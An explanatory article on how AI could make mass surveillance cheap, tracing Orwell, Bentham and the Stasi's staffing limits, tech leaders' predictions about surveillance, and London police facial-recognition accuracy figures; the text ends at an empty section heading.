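# AI surveillance of citizens and police, and the warnings of a real "1984"

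## What would AI change about surveillance?

Surveillance is the systematic watching of people, or the gathering of records about them, to influence or control what they do. Governments have long practised it on a few people at a time, such as suspected spies and known criminals. Mass surveillance is the monitoring of all or much of a population, without prior suspicion of the individuals watched. Until recently, it was limited by the number of people a state had to review material from cameras, microphones and opened letters. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do much of that work, including picking a face out of a crowd, reading a private message for its meaning and summarising one person's scattered records.

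Arguments about AI surveillance often cite two pictures of total surveillance, one from a novel and one from a plan for a prison. Both writers recognized that there were too few people to watch everyone, and they designed their systems around that shortage.

### The telescreen and the Panopticon

*Nineteen Eighty-Four* (Orwell, 1949) imagines Britain as a province of Oceania, a superstate ruled by a single Party. Winston Smith, an ordinary Party member, has a telescreen on the wall of his flat, a metal plaque that broadcasts propaganda while picking up any sound above a very low whisper and anything in its field of view. He can turn it down but never off. There is "no way of knowing whether you were being watched", and he can only guess how often the Thought Police tune in to any one screen, so he arranges his face before he turns towards it. When he starts a diary, he writes in an alcove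 that the screen happens not to cover. Oceania no longer has any laws, but he could be put to death for keeping the diary.

In Orwell's novel, most of the "proles", the workers who make up 85 percent of Oceania's population, have no telescreen at home. A few agents move among them and eliminate anyone who looks capable of becoming dangerous. According to a forbidden book within the novel, the system reaches every citizen "important enough to be worth watching". Orwell's figures imply that even this must be partly bluff. The Inner Party has six million members, a little under 2 percent of the population, so Oceania has slightly over 300 million people and the whole Party has about 45 million members. Giving each Party member a watcher around the clock, in eight-hour shifts, would take about 135 million watchers, three times the Party's membership.

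In a statement for the United Automobile Workers, an American trade union, Orwell wrote that the society he described in *1984* would not necessarily arrive, but that "something resembling it could arrive".

The prison plan is a century and a half older. In letters dated 1787, reprinted in *The Works of Jeremy Bentham, vol. 4* (1843), the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham described the Panopticon, a circular building that his brother Samuel had devised. Cells line the outer wall, with an inspector's lodge in the middle. Each cell has a window on the outside and a thin iron grating on the inside, so daylight passes through and the inspector can see the prisoner. After dark, lamps with reflectors light the cells. The prisoners cannot see into the lodge because blinds cover its windows. Bentham also added partitions inside it, because light shining straight through would have let the prisoners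 see whether anyone was there.

Bentham ideally wanted the inspector to watch every inmate at every instant. Since that was impossible, he designed the prison so that each inmate would have reason to think he was being watched and no way to find out otherwise. An empty inspector's lodge could then control a full prison, provided nobody learned that it was empty. Bentham thought the same design would suit factories, hospitals and schools. The British government bought a site for the prison, but in March 1811 Bentham was still waiting for a final decision, as Davie recounts in *The glass lantern shattered*. The prison was never built. Michel Foucault, the French philosopher who made the Panopticon a byword for modern power in the 1970s, called its surveillance "permanent in its effects, even if it is discontinuous in its action".

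The telescreen and the Panopticon both let a few watchers control many people, who behave because someone might be looking. The authorities rely on this uncertainty because they don't have enough watchers to observe everyone all the time. But an inmate who breaks a rule and gets away with it learns that the guards aren't always watching. If machines did the watching, the authorities would no longer need to rely on uncertainty, and an inmate who guessed that he wasn't being watched would usually be wrong.

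### East Germany and the shortage of watchers

East Germany is the standard example of a state that tried to watch its population by hand. By 1988, its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had 91,015 full-time staff and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to the BStU, the agency that kept the Stasi's files until 2021. In a country of about 16 million, that was one full-time employee for every 176 people, and one employee or collaborator for every 57.

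The count of informers is the less certain of the two numbers. The estimate was 174,000 until the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs raised it, as DW reported in *Citizen Spies* (2008). BStU researchers have explained that the higher figure rests mainly on the Stasi's own statistics for 31 December 1988.

What is known of this workforce's daily work is hard to reconcile with the BStU's description of it as large enough to keep all of East German society under total surveillance.

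Many of the 91,015 employees protected officials, checked passports or maintained buildings. Even if all of them had done only surveillance, in three shifts, each would have had to watch more than 500 people at a time.

Informers let the state watch more people. The Stasi built up its network of them after an uprising in June 1953 took it by surprise. But the total number of informers overstates how many spied directly on dissidents. A reader on the secret police published by the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archives, breaks the total down by task. Some 90,000 informers covered a particular area of responsibility, usually their own workplace. Another 30,000 or so arrangements were with people who lent the Stasi a flat, a telephone or a letterbox. Fewer than 4,000 informers worked directly against people the Stasi regarded as enemies.

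The shortage of staff is clearest in Arno Polzin's chapter on letters and telephones in the same reader, whose English edition is Daniela Münkel's *State Security* (2023). Just over 500 people inspected mail at headquarters, and about three times as many did so in the districts. According to a thesis written inside the Stasi, one evaluator read around 800 items a day, or one every 36 seconds over an eight-hour shift. Polzin doubts that anyone kept up that pace, given the variety of handwriting and the growing list of things to look for. The Leipzig office had machines that could open and reseal up to 1,000 letters a shift. The Stasi would not have had enough staff to run such machines at full capacity in every district, or to read the letters they opened.

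By the end of the 1980s the Stasi could in theory tap 4,000 domestic telephone calls at once. The department responsible employed slightly more than 1,000 people, including technicians. If all of them had listened in shifts, they could have followed about 330 lines at a time, a twelfth of the technical capacity. Recording the calls would not have helped much, since an hour of talk takes about an hour to hear. In the early 1980s the department fell so far behind on its orders that the Stasi limited it in 1983 to wired telephone traffic inside the country, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi documents.

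East Germans did not know these numbers, and many assumed they were being watched, so Bentham's principle worked even without his building. They took a click on the line or a late letter as a sign of the Stasi, often wrongly, Polzin writes. In a joke of the time, a man loses his telephone for slandering the Stasi because he had repeatedly said during calls that it was tapped. Some people glued their envelopes shut carefully or used public telephones, and some sent ironic greetings to whoever was listening.

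### Five steps, and which of them became cheap

Surveillance involves several kinds of work, which have become cheaper at very different times. Following one letter through the East German postal system is enough to tell them apart.

Stasi staff did the *collecting* in closed rooms at the sorting offices, where they took letters out of the mail under the cover name of Department 12 of the post office. For *identifying* whose letter it was, they compared names and addresses with large search boards and looked for particular handwriting. For *linking*, they recorded who wrote to whom in a card index, which they filled out from the police register of residents, as the Stasi-Mediathek describes. A courier then took the letter to a Stasi building, where others steamed it open and an evaluator did the *interpreting*, judging what it meant. *Acting* could include confiscating the letter, setting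 an informer on the writer, or summoning a friend for questioning "to clarify a matter", a summons the Stasi meant to be frightening in itself.

| Step | What computers had made cheap by 2020 | What more recent AI makes cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Phones, cameras and websites create records automatically, and storage costs little | Little that is new |
| Identifying | Face recognition, number-plate readers and phone identifiers put names to people, with some errors | Searching footage for a person from a description in ordinary words |
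| Linking | Databases join records that share a phone number, an account or a name | Inferring that records belong together when they share no such label |
| Interpreting | Keyword searches, transcription, and filters trained for one narrow task | Reading for meaning and context, in many languages, and summarising the result |
| Acting | Automatic fines and blocked accounts | Drafting warnings and case files; arrests still take people |

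Interpreting is the most important row in the table. Much of the 2020 column was already AI, including face recognition. But a state that had everybody's messages on its servers in 2020 was in some ways still in the Stasi's position, because it needed people to interpret anything subtle. A keyword search for "bomb" returned film reviews and football chat, and missed two people who had agreed on another word. Engineers could train a filter to catch something specific, such as threats of violence, but they needed many labelled examples and had to train another filter for each new question.

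Large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions about a passage, remove much of that difficulty. An official can ask in plain words which people in a town are angry about conscription and whom their friends listen to. Answering requires reading and remembering nearly everything the town's residents have written. The Stasi would have needed many more staff to do this, but a model can do the reading for far less than a human reader's wage. It will also make mistakes, and the official may have no easy way to spot them.

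AI has not made it as much easier to act on surveillance data as to interpret it, and easier interpretation can even worsen the shortage of people to act on the findings. If a system flags one person in a thousand in a country of 16 million, the police have 16,000 people to look into. They can investigate a few, or they can skip the investigation and let the software impose an automatic penalty, such as refusing a travel permit, which removes people from the last step as well.

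### Whom the state watches, and who gathers the data

Targeted surveillance starts with a suspect, when an officer names a person or telephone number to monitor. The Stasi practised both targeted and mass surveillance. Its telephone taps were always targeted, but it could check letters without having a particular address in mind. The distinction matters a lot in law because a court can ask an officer why they chose one person and not another, whereas mass surveillance starts without a particular person to ask about.

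AI blurs the line between targeted and mass surveillance because it can read everyone's messages and then pick out suspects. When people did the reading, suspicion usually had to come first, since nobody would spend an evaluator's day on a stranger for no reason. A government using AI this way might accurately say that its officers only look at people under suspicion, even though a machine has screened everyone. Bulk storage also blurs the line, because the state keeps records on everyone but consults them one name at a time. How intrusive that is depends heavily on who may search the records and why, and changing those rules is much easier than building a network of cameras.

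The state does not have to collect the data itself, either. The Stasi had to steam open letters, but today phone companies, app makers, shops and advertisers record people's movements, purchases and conversations for business reasons. A government can demand these records, typically with a court order or some other legal instrument, or it can buy them from data brokers, the firms that trade in personal data. Personal data that anyone can buy from brokers, such as location histories, is usually called commercially available information. Buying it may let a government avoid the judge whom a demand would have involved. It also means that a country can acquire most of the data needed for mass surveillance without its government ever having decided to build such a system.

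Wolfgang Schmidt, a former Stasi lieutenant colonel, once ran the department responsible for churches, culture and the political underground. Spiekermann (2014), in *The Stasi and the HV A*, quotes his reaction to news of what Western intelligence services were collecting: "for us, this would have been a dream come true". Schmidt also argued that there was no structural difference between those services and his own. Roland Jahn, then head of the Stasi files agency, objected that there were important differences. Schmidt is right at least that the Stasi would gladly have used the equipment.

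 It does not follow that every state with the equipment will behave as the Stasi did.

The warnings of a real "1984" depend on whether cheap interpretation by AI makes total surveillance likely, and whether anything would stop it. Some heads of technology companies already predict that machines will watch everyone, and a few of them approve. In East Germany, most telephone calls went unheard because there were too few people to listen, whatever the minister wanted. Once software can listen, that shortage no longer limits surveillance. Voters or courts might impose a limit instead, or the companies that build the models might refuse to supply them. Surveillance on this scale might also defeat its own purpose, through false alarms or because people who expect to be overheard stop saying what they think.

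## Who predicts surveillance of everyone, and who welcomes it?

Larry Ellison, the co-founder and chairman of the software company Oracle, welcomes surveillance of everyone. At a meeting for financial analysts on 12 September 2024, he described a world in which body cameras, cars and drones stream video to Oracle's data centres, where AI monitors all of it. "Citizens will be on their best behavior, because we're constantly recording and reporting everything," he said, according to the transcript in 404 Media's *Larry Ellison's AI-Powered Surveillance Dystopia Is Already Here*.

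Most other technology leaders who expect surveillance on this scale fear it. The reasons given on both their side and Ellison's vary a good deal in quality.

### Ellison's case for watching everyone

Ellison's main example was the death of a man beaten by five police officers in Memphis, Tennessee. He argued that his system would make such a killing impossible. The officers' cameras would send the video to headquarters, software would recognise the beating, and an alarm would reach the chief of police immediately. He also wanted AI cameras to spot intruders in schools, and drones to follow fleeing cars so that the police needn't chase them.

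One serious argument for such surveillance is deterrence. People break rules partly because they expect to get away with it. If constant monitoring by software made detection nearly certain, courts could deter people with milder punishments. Ellison's cameras would also record the police, though the usual complaint about surveillance is that it strengthens the state against the citizen. A citizen whom the police beat would have a recording of it from a camera that the officer couldn't switch off.

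The symmetry between police and citizens is weaker than it looks, though. When the software detects misconduct by an officer, it alerts the sheriff or the chief, who may be protecting the officer or may have ordered it. Officers could ask for privacy at lunch or in the bathroom, and those recordings could then be opened only with a court order. Ellison described no such protection for anyone else. He also didn't say whose idea of good behaviour the system would enforce, and a police chief could set the same software to look for beatings or for people carrying placards.

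Philip Lukens, a former police chief of Alliance, Nebraska, agreed with Ellison that AI could help hold officers to account. But in Police1's *AI in policing* he warned of a fine line between promoting good behaviour and creating a chilling effect, where "people alter their actions out of fear". 404 Media objected that everything on Ellison's list, from licence-plate readers to police drones, already exists in some form, yet crime has continued. It added that these systems regularly mistake one person for another or raise false alarms.

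Five months later, in an interview with Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, at a summit in Dubai, Ellison urged governments to put their scattered data into one database that AI models could use. Bloomberg Law's *Oracle’s Ellison Calls for Governments to Unify Data to Feed AI* (2025) lists health, agriculture, infrastructure, procurement and borders among the subjects. Ellison's stated aim was better public services, and a single health database might well improve them. But a unified database would also link records, as the Stasi did with a card index. A government that adopted both of his ideas could use software to analyze its footage and records together.

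### Bostrom's argument from catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, gave a much stronger reason for near-total monitoring than ordinary crime, which is that a new technology might destroy civilisation. Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white (helpful technologies) or grey (mixed blessings). A black ball is a technology that would by default destroy the civilisation that discovers it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck.

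One of Bostrom's imagined black balls is "easy nukes", a way of making a nuclear weapon out of glass, metal and batteries. He thinks it plausible that, if the recipe spread, more than one person in a million would use it whatever the punishment. He calls these people the "apocalyptic residual". In a world of eight billion, there would be more than 8,000 of them, and each could destroy a city.

He then goes through the milder remedies:

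- **Deterrence** fails because, by definition, these people do not care about getting caught.
- **Censorship** buys some time, but others can rediscover the recipe.
- **Restricting materials** works for enriched uranium and would be hopeless for glass and batteries.
- **Changing people's motives** achieves surprisingly little. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 percent.

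The last estimate reflects uncertainty about how many culprits it would take to bring civilisation down. The number might be one, a thousand or a million, and Bostrom treats each power of ten as roughly equally likely. Halving the residual lowers it by only about 0.3 of a power of ten. If the threshold could lie anywhere across a range of three to six powers of ten, halving the residual brings it below the threshold in only 5 to 10 percent of cases.

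The remaining option is to stop people while they are still preparing, which requires watching everybody. Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which each person wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in every direction. AI interprets the feed as it arrives, including the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a human "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" takes over and can question the wearer through the tag or send a drone or a police unit. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them. Other people and software monitor the officers.

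The names resemble those used by Orwell's Party, but Bostrom's system would need far fewer watchers than Oceania because its officers look only at what the software sends them. He calculated that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of its GDP. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He thought the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime, which would reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

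Bostrom did not recommend building such a system, and he warned that it could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose itself on everyone else, and make people "more guarded and blandly conventional". His paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments". After a TED talk on the subject in April 2019, he told the student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" (*Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*). He does think that the possibility of a black ball is a considerable reason for such monitoring, and that this reason gets stronger the more likely it is that one exists.

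Critics have disputed the premises. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that it is unclear why we must assume technology will keep developing. The first objection is weaker than it sounds, since one in a million is already few. Still, that figure is a guess, and someone who wants to destroy a city may be too disorganised to follow even easy instructions.

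A bigger difficulty is that the monitoring would have to be almost complete. A system that caught nine out of ten would leave 800 people free to destroy a city each. The monitoring would also have to cover every country, and Bostrom accepts that a state which refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would be a "delinquent" member of the international community. So the argument supports a worldwide system that almost never fails, but gives very little support to a city's camera network or Ellison's body cameras, which would not stop an "easy nukes" attack. Bostrom says his argument favours only the capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. He also concedes that stronger domestic surveillance could make conflict between states worse.

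But a government might build the system without a black ball. Bostrom describes how society could drift towards full surveillance because collecting data is cheap and convenient, until it is "just one more turn of the screw" away. A shock could bring it about faster. He suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Fear of an attack might be enough to win that support, whether or not the surveillance would prevent one.

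### Brad Smith's deadline

On 26 May 2021, Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the BBC programme *Panorama* that he was constantly reminded of Orwell's *1984* and its government that could see and hear everything. "If we're not careful, that could come to pass in 2024," he said in the episode, which was about AI in China (Pappas 2021, *Expect an Orwellian future if AI isn't kept in check*). Smith wanted legislators to act before the technology got too far ahead of them. He said facial recognition could do a lot of good, but governments could also use it to identify everyone at a demonstration, and some already did.

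In 2024 no government could see and hear everything that everyone did, so the forecast, taken literally, failed. But Smith had said only that this "could" happen if lawmakers did too little. The European Union, which had published draft rules on AI a month before the broadcast, adopted them in 2024, while the United States passed no comparable federal law. A forecast hedged in this way is almost impossible to get wrong, and it is better read as a plea for legislation.

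A case close to Smith's description later arose at his own company, Microsoft. In August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was collecting Palestinian civilians' phone calls and storing them on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had cut the unit off from some of its services, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military’s access to some cloud services* (2025). "We do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians," he told staff. By then the unit appeared to have moved the data. Intelligence sources quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

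Smith had imagined a race between technology and legislators. In this case a newspaper found the surveillance and a supplier acted, but the recordings seem to still exist.

### Amodei's route to a lasting dictatorship

Well before ChatGPT, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned that AI has "the potential to create infinitely stable dictatorships". He said this in interviews that the film-maker Tonje Hessen Schei recorded between 2016 and 2019 for the documentary *iHuman*, according to a notice on the Lifeboat Foundation's site. The short film that the *Guardian* made from the interviews in 2023 includes no explanation of how AI could do this.

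OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in his essay *Three Observations* (9 February 2025) that he wanted individuals to have more control over AI, even where that meant trade-offs with safety. He said the other likely path was "AI being used by authoritarian governments to control their population through mass surveillance". Both could happen at once, since a country could give every citizen a capable AI assistant and read everything they tell it.

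Altman also estimated in his essay that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. He did not connect this to surveillance, but at that rate, a programme of reading a country's messages that cost $1 billion one year would cost $10 million two years later.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the fullest account of how AI could keep a dictator in power in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He writes about what he calls "powerful AI", meaning a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it might be only a year or two away, or considerably further.

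Amodei argues that today's autocrats depend on people to carry out their orders, which constrains them because there are often limits to how inhumane people are willing to be. A ruler with powerful AI would need far fewer people. Researchers can test this claim about obedience by checking whether AI models are more willing than people to carry out cruel orders.

Amodei argues that powerful AI could probably break into any computer system in the world, then read and make sense of all electronic communications. It might produce a complete list of everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. It could also detect pockets of disloyalty and "stamp them out before they grow". He thinks this could amount to "a true panopticon" on a scale that does not exist today, even in China.

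The hacking is the least necessary part of this, because a government that can order its own telephone companies to hand over messages can read its citizens' mail without breaking into every computer on Earth. Making the list is harder, because it requires guessing opinions that people have never expressed, which is difficult even for a close friend. Amodei says only that it "might be frighteningly plausible" and gives no evidence of how often an AI would be right. But a ruler willing to arrest the wrong people could use even an inaccurate list.

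Surveillance is one of four tools that worry Amodei, and they would reinforce one another. Swarms of armed drones could follow every citizen and replace soldiers who might refuse to shoot. Propaganda from an AI with years of information about someone could keep that person loyal, and AI strategists could plan the whole campaign. Amodei also thinks surveillance and propaganda alone might be enough to take over a country, without a single moment when people could see what was happening and resist.

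Weaker AI might already do some of this. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) imagines that AI has replaced the staff of the IRS, the American tax authority, and argues that models of early 2026 could do much of that work, or nearly could. The agency's leaders could then order tax investigations of many of their political enemies. Even an honest, well-designed AI auditor might not notice the abuse, because it sees only one file and can't know why someone chose it, whereas a human auditor also reads the news and may become suspicious. Such abuse would not require drones, and it could happen in a democracy.

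Amodei is not much reassured by the idea that rival powers might keep one another in check. Powerful AI can help design its successor, so whoever leads may pull further ahead. Even if the powers stayed evenly matched, each could repress its own people, as the three superstates do in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, because a balance between governments doesn't protect people who have no powerful AI of their own.

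### Whom Amodei fears, and where he draws the line

Amodei ranks the possible culprits by how much they worry him:

1. **The Chinese Communist Party.** China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already runs a high-tech surveillance state, which it has used against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.
2. **Democracies that lead in AI.** They have laws and customs that stop them from turning their armies and spies on their own people. But AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around these safeguards, some of which are already eroding.
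3. **Non-democratic countries with large data centres.** Most of them cannot build leading models, but they could seize the data centres on their territory and run someone else's.
4. **AI companies.** They have the models, the computers and the expertise, and some talk to tens or hundreds of millions of users. What they lack is a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

He admits that the last entry is awkward for the head of an AI company to write.

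Amodei thinks democracies should use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He entirely rules out mass surveillance of a country's own people and mass propaganda aimed at them. He does not think existing American law is enough to prevent such surveillance. The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches, but it would probably not stop the government from recording every conversation on every street corner. Until recently nobody could have sorted through so much talk, but AI could transcribe all of it and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He therefore wants new legislation and perhaps a constitutional amendment. The limit on surveillance soon became an issue in a contract dispute between Anthropic and the US government.

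Amodei's red line covers only domestic surveillance, so a government could respect it and still read everything that people in another country write. Two allies could even watch each other's citizens and swap the results. Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from the inside, and Anthropic supplies AI to such services.

Amodei's proposal for the rest of the world is more ambitious. He wants an international taboo, and argues that large-scale surveillance with powerful AI should in some cases count as a crime against humanity. International law now reserves that term for acts such as murder, enslavement and persecution that form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Enforcement would be difficult because neither China nor the United States belongs to the International Criminal Court. Amodei acknowledges that the political mood is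 against new international norms. The measure he calls perhaps the most important, selling China no chips, chip-making tools or data centres, is one that Washington can take alone.

In September 2026, Altman came closer to the last entry on Amodei's list. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) quotes a post in which he named two ways that AI progress could go very badly. Humans could lose control of AI, or AI could concentrate enormous power. On the second, he wrote that the results could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used an extraordinarily powerful AI "to impress their worldview onto everyone else". The passage is about imposing beliefs and does not mention surveillance, so it doesn't count as a prediction that everyone will be watched. It differs from his 2025 essay, in which the only villains were authoritarian governments.

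### What the speakers stand to gain

All these executives have something to sell. Ellison was speaking to people who advise investors on Oracle's shares, and Oracle sells the body cameras he was praising. Bicheno (2024), in *Oracle Chairman looks forward to a time of total surveillance*, complained that Ellison kept steering questions back to the company. Ellison had drawn the same suspicion in 2001, when he called for a national identity card with a photograph and a thumbprint within two weeks of the 11 September attacks, and offered to donate Oracle software for it. The Register's *Make ID cards compulsory, urges Oracle boss* (2001) concluded that he was looking after his shareholders.

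Amodei's critics accuse him of profiting from alarm. The AI researcher Yann LeCun says that Anthropic exaggerates risks to win regulations that would mainly hurt freely available models, which compete with its own. David Sacks, as Donald Trump's AI adviser, also accused the company of fearmongering to influence regulators. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports both charges and adds that Anthropic supplies Claude through Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software helps American immigration officers track down migrants. A ban on selling chips to China would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, while chipmakers such as Nvidia would lose the sales.

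Altman has a similar interest in an American lead. In a July 2024 newspaper article, he presented a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies or authoritarian AI, with "no third option", as Fortune (2024) reported. Altman fears surveillance, but he does business with Larry Ellison, who welcomes it. By September 2025, OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Ellison's company, Oracle, over about five years, according to Ma (2025), in *Larry Ellison once predicted ‘citizens will be on their best behavior’*.

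Amodei rejects the accusation. He says that Anthropic has supported regulation and export controls even when the government opposed them, and that many people warned him this could lead to unfavourable treatment. He points out that the company's value rose more than sixfold in the year it did so. He means this as evidence that a company can speak plainly without hurting its business, but a critic could as easily take it as evidence that alarm is good for business. His better argument is that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, which gives nearly everyone in the industry a stronger financial reason to resist restraints than to raise alarm.

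Some critics of Amodei's essay do not doubt his motives. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with him about export controls, though he would not profit from them. But he objects that treating China so aggressively as an adversary makes a good outcome less likely. If the United States and China each race to build powerful AI for fear of the other, both may end up with the tools of repression that Amodei describes.

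A commercial interest is a reason to check an argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Ellison gains if people welcome surveillance and Amodei gains if they fear China's use of it, yet both expect machines to be capable of it. Bostrom, who sold neither cameras nor AI models, expected the same in 2019.

Motives matter more when a claim rests on the speaker's word. Historians can check whether dictators have depended on willing soldiers, and an engineer can estimate the cost of a camera network. But Amodei's sense of how soon powerful AI will arrive comes partly from "watching the last 5 years of progress from within Anthropic", a view few outsiders have. Statements deserve more trust when they go against the speaker's interests. Microsoft gave up some business when it cut off the Israeli unit, though only after a newspaper had exposed the arrangement, and the laws Amodei wants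 would rule out some government work for Anthropic. Ellison gave up nothing by making his forecast, and his shares would be worth more if investors believed it.

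## What can AI see in streets and other public places?

Larry Ellison's and Nick Bostrom's schemes both depend on software that can tell who appears in a camera feed and what they are doing. Software is good at recognising faces and number plates, and it can now search video for almost anything an officer can describe. It is much worse at judging what people intend.

Ball (2026) writes in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that London has cameras everywhere but nobody watches the footage, even when someone whose bicycle was stolen wants them to. That may change, because Mark Rowley, head of the Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main police force, plans to have AI analyse such footage, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

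### How software recognises a face

Face recognition software first finds a face in a picture. A neural network then turns the face into a list of numbers, often several hundred. Engineers train the network on many photographs of the same people, until two pictures of one person produce more similar lists than pictures of different people do. To identify someone, the software compares the new list with lists made from photographs of known people and gives each pair a similarity score.

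Two photographs of the same person rarely produce identical lists of numbers, because the light, the angle and the person's age affect the result. The software therefore scores how similar two lists are and reports a match only when the score is above a threshold chosen by whoever runs the system. Raising the threshold reduces false matches between strangers but makes the software miss more of the people it should have found.

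The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measures this trade-off. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the software that British police were using to search stored photographs. It photographed 401 volunteers, who were police cadets or came from agencies for actors and extras, and searched for them among about 180,000 police custody photographs. When the collection included a photograph of the volunteer, the software ranked it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But without a threshold, the software always returns someone's photograph, even when the right person isn't in the collection.

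| Threshold | Correct matches found | False matches, everyone | False matches, black women | False matches, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

The false matches come from searches for volunteers whose photographs were not in the collection. At a threshold of 0.70, the software matched the volunteer to someone else in about a third of those searches.

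Police use facial recognition in two main ways. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of people the police are already looking for. A retrospective search checks a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a doorbell camera or social media, against a database. British police run about 25,000 retrospective searches a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. Officers can also photograph someone and search for the face on the spot.

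The two uses put different people at risk. A false live alert may lead an officer to stop a passer-by within seconds. A false match in a retrospective search can turn someone who was never near the camera into a suspect, though investigators have more time to notice the mistake.

### Live facial recognition in London

The Met usually mounts its live cameras on a van, and officers wait nearby. The force draws up a watchlist no more than 24 hours in advance and deletes it afterwards. If the software reports a match, an officer decides whether to stop the person. The system immediately deletes the face data of people who don't match.

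According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the force scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and made 962 arrests. Ten alerts were false. Officers did not stop four of the people misidentified, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

The force has used the system more heavily since. In the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of every deployment, the entries up to 7 September total about 4.1 million faces, 2,400 alerts and 1,270 arrests. Thirteen of the alerts were confirmed mistakes. At the Notting Hill Carnival, the cameras led to 129 arrests over two days, up from 61 the year before.

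The Met usually quotes its false alerts as a share of all faces scanned, which comes to about 1 in 310,000 for 2026. For someone an officer has just stopped, the share of alerts that were false is more relevant, and it was about 1 in 190. The Met also counted nearly 40 unconfirmed alerts as true. Even if all of them were wrong, only about 2 percent of alerts would have been false.

But a correct alert doesn't mean the person has done anything wrong. Only about half of the alerts in 2026 led to an arrest. The watchlists include people under court-imposed conditions. At the 2025 Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders, three of whom were breaching their conditions.

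These results are much better than an earlier laboratory test would suggest. In that test, with the threshold at 0.6, the Met's software falsely matched 1 person in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000 faces, Computer Weekly reported. False matches rise roughly in line with the length of the watchlist, and the Met's watchlist now has about 18,000 faces. At the test's rate, adjusted for the longer watchlist, scanning 4.1 million faces would have produced more than 1,200 false alerts instead of 13. The Met now sets the threshold at 0.64, which is probably the main reason for the difference.

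A stricter threshold also lets more wanted people walk past undetected, and nobody can tell from the Met's log how many. Counting them requires a test with people whose faces are known to be on the list. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes such a test of a different company's system. The laboratory ran the new software on recordings from 2022, in which volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff nearly 4,000 times. At a threshold that some police deployments have used, the software recognised the volunteers 89 percent of the time. At the strictest setting reported in detail, it raised no false alerts but recognised them only 83 percent of the time.

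An accurate system can still be a poor use of money. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that rail police in London spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. At the Met's 2026 rate, scanning that many faces would have led to about 150 arrests. The results depend on the software, who is on the watchlist, and whether those people pass the camera.

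From October 2025 to March 2026, the Met also tested cameras attached to lampposts and other street furniture, instead of a van, in Croydon, south London. Officers monitored the feeds remotely. More than 470,000 people walked past the cameras during 24 operations, and the operations led to 173 arrests and one false alert, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026). The force credits the cameras with a 10.5 percent fall in local crime compared with a year earlier, but it gives no figure for a similar area without them, so the fall may have had other causes.

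The Croydon cameras run only when officers are present, but that rule and the choice of whom to put on the watchlist are only policies. Software that can find 18,000 wanted people in a crowd can also find as many members of an opposition party if someone loads their photographs.

### Whose faces it gets wrong

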